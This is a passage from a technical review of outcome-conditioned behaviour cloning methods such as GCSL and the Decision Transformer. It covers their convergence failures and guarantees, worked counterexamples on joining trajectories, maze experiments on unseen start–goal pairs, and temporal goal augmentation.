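- **Proposition 3.3.** In some environment, for some goal, OCBC does not achieve the highest possible return.
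- **Proposition 3.4.** In some environment, for some goal, the OCBC policy does worse than the goal-conditioned policy that collected its data.
- **Proposition 3.5.** In some environment, for some goal, every further round of OCBC lowers the return again.

All three results hold with unlimited data and a policy that fits it perfectly. They show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in practice.

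The steady decline in Proposition 3.5 occurs in the foggy town when the orders are unequal enough. Suppose nine orders in ten are for B. Starting from the perfect policies, the average policy goes north 90% of the time. After reweighting, the courier still goes north on 86% of the orders for D, and the success rate for D falls from 0.60 to 0.43. In later rounds it keeps falling towards 0.40, the success rate of a courier who always takes the wrong road, while the success rate for B recovers towards 0.60. With exact updates, this collapse happens whenever the more common goal's share of orders is at least α. If the roads were 95% reliable, the collapse would require at least 19 orders for B to every order for D.

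Averaging does no harm when two goals, such as two houses on the same street, call for similar actions. Pooling their rides then gives a less noisy estimate of the right action. If the rides for different goals never pass through the same states, there is nothing to average, because p(e | s) is zero for all but one goal in any given state. Averaging does harm when goals share states but need different actions there. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this to happen more often with many starting points, many goals and random dynamics.

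### Dividing out the average

Their remedy, *normalised OCBC*, trains a second policy on the same rides without telling it the goal. This policy, π_N, learns the average behaviour. The method then sets the new policy proportional to

β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s),

where π is the ordinary OCBC policy. Dividing π by π_N cancels the average and leaves the Q-values, so the method reweights the old policy *for that goal* and never needs to train a value function. To choose an action, the program draws several candidates from the old policy and picks one at random, with odds given by the ratio. In the foggy town, the perfect policies now stay at 0.60. A courier who starts by tossing a coin improves to 0.52, then 0.54, and eventually approaches 0.60 for both goals, even if one of them is rarely requested.

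In longer tasks, the Q-values in the ratio also depend on what the courier does, on average, after the action, and a courier bound for B behaves differently from one bound for D. When a courier sets out for one goal and reaches another, the theoretical version of the method therefore uses the ride as an example for the second goal only if the two goals' policies would have produced it with nearly equal probability, within a factor of 1 ± ε.

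Lemma 4.1 assumes finitely many states, actions and goals, and a perfect fit in every round. It guarantees that, in the limit, the expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the optimum. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the bound is 180ε, which is informative only if ε is below about 0.006. With γ = 0.99 it is 19,800ε. A filter with ε that small would let goals share data only when their policies were almost identical, which would discard most of the data that relabelling was meant to provide.

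The lemma also needs more argument than the paper supplies. Its proof first shows that the filter keeps the average Q-values within ε of the right ones, then applies a standard theorem about approximate policy iteration. The version of that theorem that gives the lemma's bound covers algorithms that switch fully to the highest-valued action in each round, whereas normalised OCBC only shifts probability towards it.

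In the main experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues left out the filter and tested the division alone. They first used a bandit with three actions and three tasks. Only the first action could solve one of the tasks. Another task could be solved by the first action with probability 0.3 or by the third with probability 0.4. Repeated OCBC found the best policy for the first of these tasks but ended up worse than it started on the other two, while the normalised version found the best policy for all three. They then used a small navigation task in which one goal came up nine times as often as the other. The normalised version learned a near-optimal route to the rare goal, but plain OCBC never did.

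The third experiment used the five simulated tasks on which GCSL had originally done well, including pushing a puck, opening a door and landing a spacecraft. The median improvement from normalising was only 3%. The researchers then skewed the tasks in two ways:

- **Skewed actions.** A trained policy collected a fixed dataset but took a random inferior action 95% of the time. Normalising improved the median result by 149%.
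- **Skewed goals.** The goals came from a narrower range, for example only half of the possible door angles. Normalising improved the median result by 62%.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the original benchmark may be accidentally easy because its data are close to uniform. The large gains appeared only after they introduced the imbalance that their theory predicts will cause trouble, so the experiments are better evidence for their explanation than for how common the problem is. They also compared the corrected method only with plain OCBC, so the results do not show whether it performs as well as TD learning. They tested the filter separately on one task, in which a point moves between rooms, and it did not reduce performance.

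They also considered whether every trajectory should count as a success at something. In a small corridor world with tasks to go far left and far right, they labelled either every state as a success for one of the two directions or only the outermost states. The stricter labelling gave better policies with plenty of data but worse ones with little, because it discarded most trajectories.

Normalising does not help with the parcel to C, because both policies in the ratio come from the same incomplete log.

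### Repeated rounds with one goal

The averaging step disappears if the courier only ever rides for one goal. Eysenbach and colleagues use this to connect OCBC with *reward-weighted regression*, the older, return-weighted form of imitation. They label each state "reward" with probability equal to the reward there and "no reward" otherwise, and always request "reward" when collecting data. The OCBC objective for "reward" is then the same as that of reward-weighted regression. A 2021 proof had already shown that reward-weighted regression converges to an optimal policy when the first policy tries every action and all rewards are positive.

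Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved convergence under different conditions and gave explicit bounds on its speed. Each round uses the update Russo analysed for a single round, which they extend from tasks with one final success or failure to tasks with rewards along the way. Their main theorem shows that the policy's value converges to that of the best policy that uses only actions the first policy already tries.

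The proof starts from the fact that no round lowers the value of any state. The values cannot exceed the optimum, so they converge. After k rounds, an action's probability is its initial probability multiplied by k ratios, one per round. Each ratio is the action's Q-value divided by the average value at the time. If the best action's Q-value stayed above the average by some fixed factor, this product would grow without limit, which is impossible for a probability. So the average must approach the best action's Q-value in every state, which is the condition for an optimal policy.

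In the neglected-arm game, the first round raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, the second to 82% and the third to 89%, close to the best possible 90%. Progress is much slower when the actions have nearly equal success rates. With Russo's two arms, which succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, the policy takes 110 rounds to come within 0.001 of the best success rate. Brun and Sun's bound for one-step tasks guarantees this after 346 rounds. The number of rounds in that bound grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is now the remaining distance from the optimum, but the multiplier on that logarithm grows without limit as the second-best action approaches the best.

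For longer tasks with discounting, the bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent can be very large. With γ = 0.9 and a first policy under which the best action in the worst state is worth 0.5, Brun and Sun's formula gives an exponent of about 98. In standard dynamic programming, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The theorem therefore proves convergence but gives no useful estimate of how long it takes. Brun and Sun stress that these are worst-case bounds and that typical problems may converge faster.

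Like Russo, they see advantages in the slowness. Every action the first policy tried keeps some probability, so the policy's own trials can still provide estimates for all of them. An algorithm that switches to a single best action stops learning about the others. But this argument relies on exact updates. With a finite batch of trials, a rare action may have no successes, and imitation then sets its probability to zero for all later rounds.

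As in Russo's guarantee, the first policy must have some chance of earning reward from every state. Brun and Sun remove states of zero value from the problem, so the policy does not learn to act there.

This theorem is compatible with the 2022 counterexamples, as the foggy town example shows. If every order is for B, the courier always tries to reach B, and each round multiplies the odds of going north by 1.5. The success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.52 to 0.54, and reaches 0.597 after ten rounds. If half the orders are for D, the first round is identical, but the courier's rides for D then pull the average back to 50–50 before each reweighting, and the success rate stays at 0.52. The two cases differ in whether the rides used in the next round all pursued the same goal.

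### Keeping the goals apart

A developer with many goals could get the single-goal guarantee by training only on episodes that reached the goal the user had requested. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the program keeps only those recordings, and only ones that ran to the end of the episode, the update for each goal becomes reward-weighted regression and converges. The paper adds that this leaves far fewer examples and slows learning. With a thousand possible destinations, an untrained courier would rarely reach the requested one, and hindsight relabelling was introduced to learn from those misses.

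Upside-down RL sometimes achieves this separation by accident. Its original implementation stores the best episodes so far and requests high returns. In a task where the return is either 0 or 1, the store fills with episodes in which the program requested 1 and the policy earned 1, so the method becomes reward-weighted regression. Storing the best episodes can backfire in tasks like the jackpot game, because the store fills with lucky gambles.

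### Many goals in a nearly predictable world

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues also asked what happens when goals do share data but the environment has little randomness. Their analysis covers upside-down RL, GCSL and the Online Decision Transformer, a version of the Decision Transformer that keeps training on episodes it collects. In this setting, a command specifies a goal and the exact number of steps in which to reach it.

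One round is enough if the environment is fully deterministic and the first policy gives every action some probability. If the courier reached goal g in h steps after action a in a recording, then a can lead to g in h steps with certainty. An action that cannot do this has a Q-value of exactly zero, so reweighting removes it however often the courier took it for other goals. Averaging still mixes the goals, but this only affects how the policy divides its choices among equally good actions.

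Whether the command includes a number of steps matters here. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse policies that receive only a goal, with nearer goals weighted more heavily. Such a policy still gives some probability to a detour that eventually reaches the goal, even in a deterministic town, because the detour's Q-value is above zero.

For any fixed number of rounds and any tolerance, the policy's success rate stays within that tolerance of the best possible rate if the environment's randomness is low enough. Štrupl and colleagues had to prove this indirectly, because the policy can jump when the environment changes slightly. A tiny change in the fog may sharply change how often the policy takes each of two equally good roads, while its success rate hardly moves. The researchers also give examples of substantially random environments where the success rate jumps after an arbitrarily small change,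 so the guarantee applies only near determinism.

The guarantee does not specify how much randomness is tolerable after many rounds, and the limit could shrink with each one. For unlimited rounds of the original method, the researchers proved stability when episodes can start from every relevant combination of state and command, and when the optimal policy is unique. They left the general case open. They did prove a general result for a modified method that mixes a fixed share of random actions into every new policy, as a stand-in for the randomness bonus in the Online Decision Transformer. Because some actions remain random, the modified method's policy can never become fully optimal.

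In their simulations of a random walk on three positions, the success rate was usually highest after one to three rounds. When the environment was close to deterministic, further rounds helped or did little harm. With more randomness, performance rose quickly and then slowly declined, and with a lot of randomness the rounds made it worse. Developers had often treated repetition as an essential part of GCSL, but these results suggest stopping early when outcomes depend on chance.

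The deterministic result does not solve the courier's original problem, because it assumes that the first policy tries every road for every order and that the log is long enough to contain complete rides from A to C.

Fresh data could still close the gap. Where the data contain no example to copy, Štrupl and colleagues let the policy choose at random. A courier at A with an order for C would go north half the time, cross the bridge to B and follow the road recorded on Wednesday's ride to C. The new log would then contain a ride from A to C, which the next round could copy. Longer routes are harder to find by chance. A route with ten unfamiliar two-way junctions would come up about once in 1,024 attempts. Offline methods such as the Decision Transformer cannot find routes this way because they never collect new rides.

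## Worked counterexamples on joining trajectories

None of the guarantees above covers the courier's parcel for C, because no recording connects A to C. A missing guarantee does not show that a method fails, so theorists have also built small worlds where they can work out the result by hand. The worlds below are deterministic, which rules out bad luck as the cause of failure. In each, a large enough log contains every step of the best solution.

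### Three states and two sources of data

In an appendix, Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a world with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and episodes of two actions. The only reward is 1, for taking action a₁ in s₂. Two processes produce the data. One always starts in s₀ and picks its first action by a coin toss. From s₀, action a₁ leads to s₂, where this process always takes a₀, so all its episodes return 0. The other process always starts in s₁, moves to s₂ and takes a₁, so all its episodes return 1.

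The test starts in s₀, where the best plan is to take a₁ twice. No episode contains both steps, although one process produces the first and the other produces the second. TD learning finds the plan easily. Taking a₁ in s₂ is worth 1, so taking a₁ in s₀, which leads to s₂, is also worth 1.

A return-conditioned policy with unlimited data copies these frequencies:

| State | Return requested | Share of a₁ in matching recordings |
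|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 | No recording matches |
| s₀ | 0 | 50% |
| s₂ | 1 | 100% |
| s₂ | 0 | 0% |

If the user requests 1 in s₀, the policy is undefined. If the user requests 0, the policy goes to s₂ half the time. It has earned nothing on the way, so the usual rule of subtracting past rewards leaves the request at 0, and the policy takes the worthless action. Standard return conditioning therefore never earns anything from s₀. (The paper prints s₁ in two places where this argument needs s₀.)

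A user could get around this by requesting 0 in s₀ and switching to 1 on arrival in s₂. The policy would then succeed half the time, and no other choice of requests does better. But the user would need to know that s₂ can be worth 1, which is what TD learning computes. Switching requests also fails for a Decision Transformer, which reads the whole episode so far. No recording that began in s₀ returned 1, so the training data never pairs such a history with a request for 1.

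The failure depends on the two processes staying separate. If a single process had chosen its action in s₂ regardless of where the episode started, some episodes would have gone from s₀ to the reward, and a request for a return of 1 would have reproduced them.

### A rare run of good choices

Return conditioning can also fail when the best trajectory is possible but very rare. The same paper gives a second deterministic environment, with four states and episodes of H steps. From the start state s₁, action a₁ leads to s₂ and action a₂ leads to s₃. Each further a₁ gives a reward of 1 in s₂ and 0.5 in s₃, and any other action ends the rewards. The behaviour policy goes to s₂ or s₃ with equal probability. At each later step, it chooses a₁ with probability 0.1 in s₂ and 0.5 in s₃.

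Going to s₂ is better, since with H = 20 the best possible return is 19 through s₂ and 9.5 through s₃. If the user requests a return of 3, reaching it in s₂ takes three good choices in a row, which has a probability of at most 0.1³ = 0.001. In s₃ it takes six good choices and then a bad one, which has a probability of about 0.008. Recordings that returned 3 therefore came through s₃ at least eight times as often as through s₂, so the conditioned policy usually goes to s₃.

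Raising the request makes this worse, because each extra unit of return multiplies the odds in favour of s₃ by 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5. As the request rises, the preference reverses only once the request exceeds the maximum return from s₃. A return above H/2 requires at least H/2 good choices in a row in s₂, which has probability at most 0.5 × 0.1^(H/2). For H = 20, this is at most one recording in 20 billion. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that finding a useful policy takes on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories. A request for 0 also favours s₂, but only because most visits to s₂ earn nothing, and the policy then earns nothing too.

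Dynamic programming needs only one example of each individual step that matters. The rarest of these is taking a₁ in s₂, which appears in one episode out of 20, so the chance that a log of 100 episodes never includes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. One example shows that the action gives a reward of 1 and leads back to s₂, and repeated updates then build up the value of staying there.

The learner has this advantage only if it treats s₂ as the same state at every step. If it kept a separate value for s₂ at step 15, it would need recordings that were still earning reward at step 15, and those are exponentially rare too.

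Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that a small, well-structured policy class can generalise from low returns to high ones. That would not fill the gap in this world, because the trend in the common recordings points the wrong way. A neural network that extended the trend to a request for 19 would choose s₃ with even more confidence.

The researchers also tested the idea with trained networks. A point moved around a plane in a random walk biased towards the top right, with the goal region in the centre. They labelled the walks with three different reward functions:

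- One paid 1 inside the goal and −1 in a ring around it. Most walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they gained, and the return-conditioned policies never achieved a positive return.
- One paid 1 inside the goal and nothing elsewhere. This was also hard for the return-conditioned policies, though less so.
- One paid more the closer the point came to the goal. The return-conditioned policies did well, though still not as well as implicit Q-learning, a stable form of dynamic programming for fixed datasets.

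The rewards alone changed, so the difference came from how much the whole-trajectory return revealed about where to go.

### Two paths that cross

The example by Ghugare and colleagues uses goals instead of returns. It has five states and two actions, *up* and *right*. One data-collecting policy goes up from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. Another goes right from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. States 4 and 5 are final. Each policy supplies half the recordings, which are not labeled by policy. No recording goes from state 2 to state 4, however many are collected.

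Now clone the pooled recordings without any goal. In each state, the cloned policy β averages the two policies in proportion to their visits there, just as relabelling averages the policies for different goals. In state 3 both policies are equally common, so the clone goes up half the time and right half the time. A standard theorem guarantees that the clone visits every state as often, on average, as the two original policies together. But it connects the states differently:

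| Start and end | Share of recordings | Share of the clone's trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 to 5 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 to 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 to 5 | 50% | 25% |

Half of all trips end in state 4 in both columns, but the pairs differ. Lemma 4.1 in the paper states this in general form. There are sets of policies for which, for some state s and goal g,

average over h of p_h(g | s) × p_h(s) ≠ p_β(g | s) × p_β(s),

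where p_h and p_β are the discounted frequencies with which policy h and the clone visit states. The proof evaluates both sides for s = 2 and g = 4. The left side is 0. On the right, the clone starts in state 2 half the time, which gives p_β(2) = (1 − γ)/2. From there it reaches state 4 after two steps with probability ½ and stays, which gives p_β(4 | 2) = γ²/2. The product is (1 − γ)γ²/4, or about 0.02 for γ = 0.9. (The paper's last line has a slightly different expression, which is also never zero.)

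This difference is the basis of the formal definition of *combinatorial generalisation*. Let f(s, g) be a measure of how well a goal-conditioned policy π gets from s to g, such as its success rate. The definition compares two averages:

(average f over pairs that the clone β produces) − (average f over pairs that single data-collecting policies produce).

The second average covers the pairs on which OCBC trains. A policy generalises in this sense if the two averages are close. In the five-state world, counting only trips from start to end, a policy that handles just the recorded pairs scores 50% on the first average and 100% on the second, a gap of 50 points. The gap alone doesn't show how well a policy performs, because a policy that fails on every pair has a gap of zero.

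Joining separate paths is only one of three abilities called stitching. The others are using good paths that are rare in the data, and evaluating other policies and repeatedly improving on them. Ghugare and colleagues credit Q-learning with all three. They credit SARSA, a TD method that averages over the actions taken instead of picking the best one, with only the first two.

By this classification, the four-state world tests whether a method can use rare paths. Its best trajectory has a positive probability, so with unlimited data a user who requested 19 would get it. The three-state and five-state worlds test whether a method can join paths that never occur together, so more data of the same kind does not help.

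### "No guarantee" and "cannot"

Lemma 4.1 compares two distributions of start–goal pairs, without reference to any trained policy, and shows that a test can include pairs that never occur in training. Ghugare and colleagues therefore say that OCBC methods "do not have any guarantees" on such pairs, since the usual theory of supervised learning covers only test cases drawn from the training distribution. They also hypothesise, more strongly, that these methods lack combinatorial generalisation, and they test this in maze experiments.

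Brandfonbrener and colleagues go further, calling RCSL "fundamentally limited in ways that DP [dynamic programming] is not" and writing that the gap "cannot be bridged within the RCSL paradigm". In their appendix, however, they concede that a network might extrapolate correctly to a return of 1 from s₀, though this did not happen in their controlled tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which cites their paper among others, makes the milder claim that when no recording contains the full solution, a return-conditioned model "may not invent it reliably".

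Experiments in small environments support the milder wording. Ghugare and colleagues trained a goal-conditioned Decision Transformer ten times on each of four small datasets, then tested it on a start state and goal that no recorded trajectory connected. In two of the datasets, the data-collecting policies acted randomly in two of the states, which removed a shortcut.

| Dataset | Shortcut that fits the recordings | Runs that solved the unseen pair |
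|---|---|---|
| Five states | Ignore the goal (succeeds) or ignore the state (fails) | 3 of 10 |
| Five states, random choices | Ignore the state (fails) | 0 of 10 |
| Seven states | Ignore the goal (succeeds) | 10 of 10 |
| Seven states, random choices | None that succeeds | 0 of 10 |

The researchers confirmed the shortcuts by changing the goal or the state and checking that the output stayed the same. In the first dataset, both shortcuts fit the training data perfectly, and which one a run learned depended on its random starting weights. A network can therefore give the right answer on an unseen pair, but in these runs it did so by ignoring the goal, which worked only because of how the data happened to be arranged. Ignoring the goal would not work reliably for a courier's policy at A, where the log includes both roads.

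*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the three-state example as intuitive but "without a rigorous theorem". It proves an impossibility theorem for a narrower class of methods, those that see only separate triples of state, return still to come, and action. The proof uses two worlds, each with one state, two actions (left and right) and two steps per episode. In world 1, the right action gives a reward of 1 at the first step, and the left action gives a reward of 1 at the second. In world 2, the left action gives a reward of 1 at both steps. All other rewards are 0.

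| World | Recording | Rewards | Triples (return still to come, action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 0, 1 | (1, left), (1, left) |
| 1 | right, right | 1, 0 | (1, right), (0, right) |
| 2 | left, right | 1, 0 | (1, left), (0, right) |
| 2 | right, left | 0, 1 | (1, right), (1, left) |

The two worlds produce the same four triples, even if each triple includes its step number. The best return is 2 in both, but it requires starting with right in world 1 and left in world 2. If a learner starts left with probability p, its expected first reward is 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2, so in at least one world it falls half a point or more short of the best return. This holds for a network of any size trained on any amount of such data.

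The same reasoning gives a stronger result for the three-state example than its creators claimed. If a₀ and a₁ swapped effects in s₀, the correct first action would change but the triples would not, because the process that generates them chooses between the two actions by coin toss and always returns 0. So no learner that sees only the triples can succeed more than half the time in both versions.

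The theorem does not extend to learners that see whole recordings. In world 1 each recording repeats one action, and in world 2 the actions alternate, so a model that reads sequences could tell the worlds apart. For the Decision Transformer, Zhou and colleagues therefore needed an extra assumption, that the model responds to a history missing from the data with a mixture of its responses to recorded histories that end in the same state. Their example has two steps, and at each step a₁ gives a reward of 0 and a₂ a reward of 1. The data contain only the sequences a₁, a₂ and a₂, a₁, which both return 1. Under the assumption, the model responds to a request for 2 as it does to a request for 1, by choosing its first action at random with equal probability, so it sometimes starts with a₁. But whether networks respond to new requests this way is the point in dispute. A network that had learned at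 the second step that higher requests go with a₂ might apply the pattern to the first step too.

The impossibility also does not carry over to goals that are states. In the five-state world, hindsight relabelling yields the triples (2, up, 3) and (3, right, 4), which together show how to get from 2 to 4. Returns carry no such information, because a return does not identify the state where two paths meet. Ghugare and colleagues make the general point that the training data hold enough information in theory, but the algorithm has to extract it. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to a missing built-in assumption. Cloning treats each triple as a separate example, and nothing in its objective reflects that the recordings come from one world whose states connect.

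Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a policy with suitable structure can handle pairs of start and goal states it never trained on. The policy chooses the action that leaves the smallest distance to the goal. This distance may differ by direction but always obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). If such a policy acts optimally for every pair of states closer than some threshold c, it acts optimally for all pairs. For a goal up to 2c away, the policy picks the same action as it would for a waypoint within c on the way to the goal. Repeating this step extends the result to 4c, 8c and so on.

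For the courier, the distance from A to C could be no more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, and a policy that followed this distance would head for B. The theorem requires optimal behaviour on short trips everywhere and takes the distance as given. Plain cloning has no such distance, so the result shows that generalising to unseen pairs is possible, but not that OCBC does it. All these worlds also let recordings meet in exactly the same state, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues stress seldom happens in larger worlds.

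## Controlled experiments with unseen start–goal pairs

The five-state world is small enough that one can check by hand which start–goal pairs are missing from the recordings. In larger worlds, researchers get the same control by collecting the data themselves, leaving out certain routes, and testing the trained policy on those routes. In the first such experiment, researchers reported that imitation could stitch. Later experiments showed that it mostly could not, and much of the difference in results comes from how the researchers produced the recordings.

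### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues made the positive claim in the paper that introduced the Decision Transformer. They recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps each on a fixed network of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. The return in this task is minus the number of steps still needed to reach the goal.

The user of an ordinary Decision Transformer has to supply a target return. In this task the right target differs from node to node, and a user who knew it would already know the length of the shortest path. Chen and colleagues therefore had the model predict how likely each return was from the current node. The program then multiplied each probability by a weight that is larger for short paths, (11 − k)¹⁰ for a path of k steps. A three-step path gets a weight of 8¹⁰ and a six-step path 5¹⁰, so the program favours the three-step path unless the model gives the six-step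 return more than about 110 times the probability.

The generated paths were nearly as short as possible. Many repeated a stretch of a recorded walk, but 15.8% matched no recorded stretch, and Chen and colleagues counted these as stitched.

One random process produced all 1,000 walks, and each step depended only on the current node, so a longer log could have included any path the walks missed. In the classification by Ghugare and colleagues, the experiment therefore tests whether a method can use rare paths, not whether it can join paths that never occur together, as the courier must when every Monday ride stops at B.

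The preference for short paths also matters because it lets the program choose a new, higher target at every node, like a user who switches requests midway in the three-state example. Chen and colleagues did not use this preference in their other experiments, where the user sets a single target at the start. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the Decision Transformer stitches when run in the usual way.

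### A point, a wall and a distraction

Brandfonbrener and colleagues controlled the data more tightly. In their random-walk experiment with three reward functions, described in the previous section, they recorded 100 walks of 400 steps for each dataset. They also tried several target returns, using 80%, 100% and 120% of the best recorded return for RvS and six values between 0 and 300 for the Decision Transformer. They tried more settings for the Decision Transformer than for any other method, and it still performed poorly. A badly chosen target is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failures.

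TD learning also had trouble. TD3+BC, a simple TD method with an added cloning term, was sometimes unstable in training even with the most informative reward, because the walks did not cover the whole plane.

Two further datasets vary the routes in an environment where a wall limits the ways to the goal and the agent receives a reward only inside the goal region. Neither dataset contains a trajectory from the test's starting area to the goal.

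| Dataset | Recorded routes | RvS | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch-easy | From the start upwards; from the left side to the goal | Almost as good as TD learning | Fails |
| Stitch-hard | The same two, plus a third from the start to the right | Fails | Fails |

On stitch-easy, every recording from the start goes up, apart from some random noise, so RvS goes up whatever return the user requests. This takes it to places that the left-hand recordings pass through, where requesting a high return directs it to the goal. Stitch-hard adds a distraction by making right the most common direction at the start, and RvS goes right instead of up.

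Brandfonbrener and colleagues concluded that conditioning had not caused the success on stitch-easy and that "the learned policy simply defaults to the behavior". Their comparison with a cruder method supports this. The method cloned only the best-scoring 2% or 10% of recordings, with no return as input, and RvS beat it on stitch-easy but not on stitch-hard.

However, TD3+BC also performed poorly on Stitch-hard, so the results there are not a clean comparison of imitation and TD learning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the causes are TD3+BC's instability and its cloning term, which pulls the policy towards the most common action.

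The Decision Transformer fails on stitch-easy for a different reason. RvS uses only the current state, while the transformer also uses the recent history of the episode. Every recorded trajectory that begins at the start continues to the top of the plane, so when the transformer's history begins at the start, it also continues to the top and never turns towards the goal.

This history usually helps. When Chen and colleagues cut the transformer's input to a single step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on the Atari game Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggested that the history helps the model identify which policy produced a recording. This is useful when a dataset mixes good players with bad ones, but it does harm in a stitching task, because the solution has to leave one policy's route and continue on another's.

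*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) bases its remedy on this idea, adjusting the length of the model's history as it acts so that it can switch more easily from one recorded route to another. But history cannot be the whole problem, because RvS uses none and still failed on stitch-hard.

### Mazes divided into districts

These datasets are small, and each contains only one route to discover. Ghugare and colleagues built a larger test with many routes. They used the U-shaped, medium and large mazes from D4RL, a standard collection of offline RL datasets. In one version a ball rolls through the maze, and in the other a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" walks through it. They collected new data because the original datasets already contained most of the start–goal pairs in the test.

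In their experiments, each data-collecting policy travels between random places in its own region of the maze, and neighbouring regions overlap only slightly. They then test whether the trained policy can go from a place in one region to a place in another. Each task uses two to six such start–goal pairs, and they measure how often the policy reaches the goal across five training runs with different random seeds.

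The new recordings also remove a regularity found in the original ones. The original data-collecting policy always moved right in the top row of the U-shaped maze, so a policy could learn to move right there without looking at the goal and be correct every time. In the new recordings, the ball travels along the top row in both directions, depending on its start and goal, so ignoring the goal no longer works.

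Ghugare and colleagues tested RvS and a Decision Transformer that takes a goal instead of a return, and both struggled on the unseen pairs. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) lists RvS success rates on the three ball mazes: 17% in the U-shaped maze, 1% in the medium one and 3% in the large one. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, ran both methods on the same datasets, again with five seeds, and found that they struggled there too, most of all in the U-shaped and large mazes.

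Lei, Zhuang and colleagues also plotted the routes that several methods took across the medium maze, from the bottom left to the top right. The Decision Transformer did not reach the goal, but implicit Q-learning, a TD method, reached it using the same recordings. The recordings therefore held enough information to solve the task.

The goals in the mazes are places. To test returns, Ghugare and colleagues built a task in which an agent sees a simulated room as a series of first-person images. The agent has to pick up two keys and go back to where it started, and each key earns a reward of 1. The researchers recorded the agent while controlling it by hand, collecting only one key in some recordings and only the other key in the rest. At test time they requested a return of 2. This return is unseen in two of the senses given at the start of the report, because no recording earned 2 and earning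 it requires joining behaviour from both kinds of recording. The task is also harder to observe than the mazes, because the agent sees only part of the room at any moment.

### More data and deeper networks

Ghugare and colleagues tested whether these policies failed because they had too little training data. They trained the Decision Transformer on 10 million transitions (single recorded steps) for each ball maze, ten times as many as before, but its success on the unseen pairs hardly improved. This fits their lemma about the five-state world.

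A later study scaled the data much further. Lei, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *MGDA*, used the same ball mazes to test *weighted* imitation methods, which copy recorded actions but give more weight to those on the better routes to a goal. Their results for one of these methods, DWSL, are the percentages of test trips that succeeded, averaged over five seeds with 100 trips each:

| Transitions | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Large maze | Average |
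|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 21 | 11 | 28 |
| 1 million | 51 | 22 | 16 | 30 |
| 10 million | 56 | 24 | 16 | 32 |
| 100 million | 64 | 28 | 21 | 38 |

A thousand times as much data raised the average by ten points, and the policy still failed on most trips. Lei, Zhang and Wang read these numbers as showing that more data did not help, which is slightly too strong. The weighting also does not solve the problem for unseen pairs, because it helps to choose between recorded routes from a state to a goal, and an unseen pair has none.

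Ghugare and colleagues also tested network size. They added layers to their three-layer Decision Transformer and found no effect on its success averaged over the ball mazes. This result is narrower than the one on data because they varied only the depth of one fairly small architecture, so it doesn't rule out gains from much larger models or wider networks. Bortkiewicz and colleagues later found that network size matters a good deal for stitching in methods that learn values.

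### Why plain imitation sometimes succeeds

Success rates in these mazes were low but not always zero. Ghugare and colleagues believe the few successes came from accidental regularities in the recordings, not from an ability to combine recordings.

In the five-state and seven-state worlds, the Decision Transformer likewise solved unseen pairs only by ignoring the goal. RvS's success on stitch-easy looks like the same effect with a continuous state, since a policy that ignored the requested return at the start would have gone the right way.

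Ghugare and colleagues compare the problem to a known failure in image recognition. In a dataset called Waterbirds, most pictures of water birds have water in the background, so a classifier may learn to recognise the water and then mislabel a duck standing in a field. Researchers usually try to make the classifier ignore the background. A courier's policy cannot ignore either input, because it needs both the courier's location and the parcel's destination.

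The direct evidence for this explanation comes from the small worlds, though it plausibly extends to the mazes. The rolling ball may also reach a few goals in other regions for more ordinary reasons, such as a goal being close to the overlap.

### Borrowing goals from other recordings

If the trouble is that certain pairs never occur in training, a researcher can try adding them. Ghugare and colleagues proposed *temporal goal augmentation*, which leaves the network and the imitation objective alone and changes only some of the goal labels. It works as follows:

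1. Before training, sort all recorded states into groups of nearby states. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with 20 groups for the U-shaped maze, 40 for the medium one and 80 for the large one.
2. Draw a training example (s, a, g) in the usual way, with g from later in the same recording.
3. With probability 0.5, pick a random state w from the same group as g. This *waypoint* may belong to a different recording.
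4. Pick a state that comes after w in w's own recording, and use it as the goal in place of g.
5. Train the policy to take action a in state s for that new goal.

In the courier example, suppose step 2 draws Monday's triple (A, north, B). Wednesday's ride also visited B, so step 3 may pick Wednesday's B as the waypoint. Step 4 then moves along Wednesday's ride to C, and the training example becomes (A, north, C). The log lacked this triple, and ordinary imitation can now learn from it.

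Adding this to an existing outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning (OCBC) program takes about five lines of code. Unlike temporal-difference (TD) learning, it doesn't estimate values or update one estimate using another.

Ghugare and colleagues proved that a single round of augmentation draws goals approximately from trajectories that switch between data-collecting policies exactly once. This falls between plain relabelling, where one policy produces the whole trajectory, and cloning all the data together, which acts as if a new policy were chosen at every state and can produce any combination of routes.

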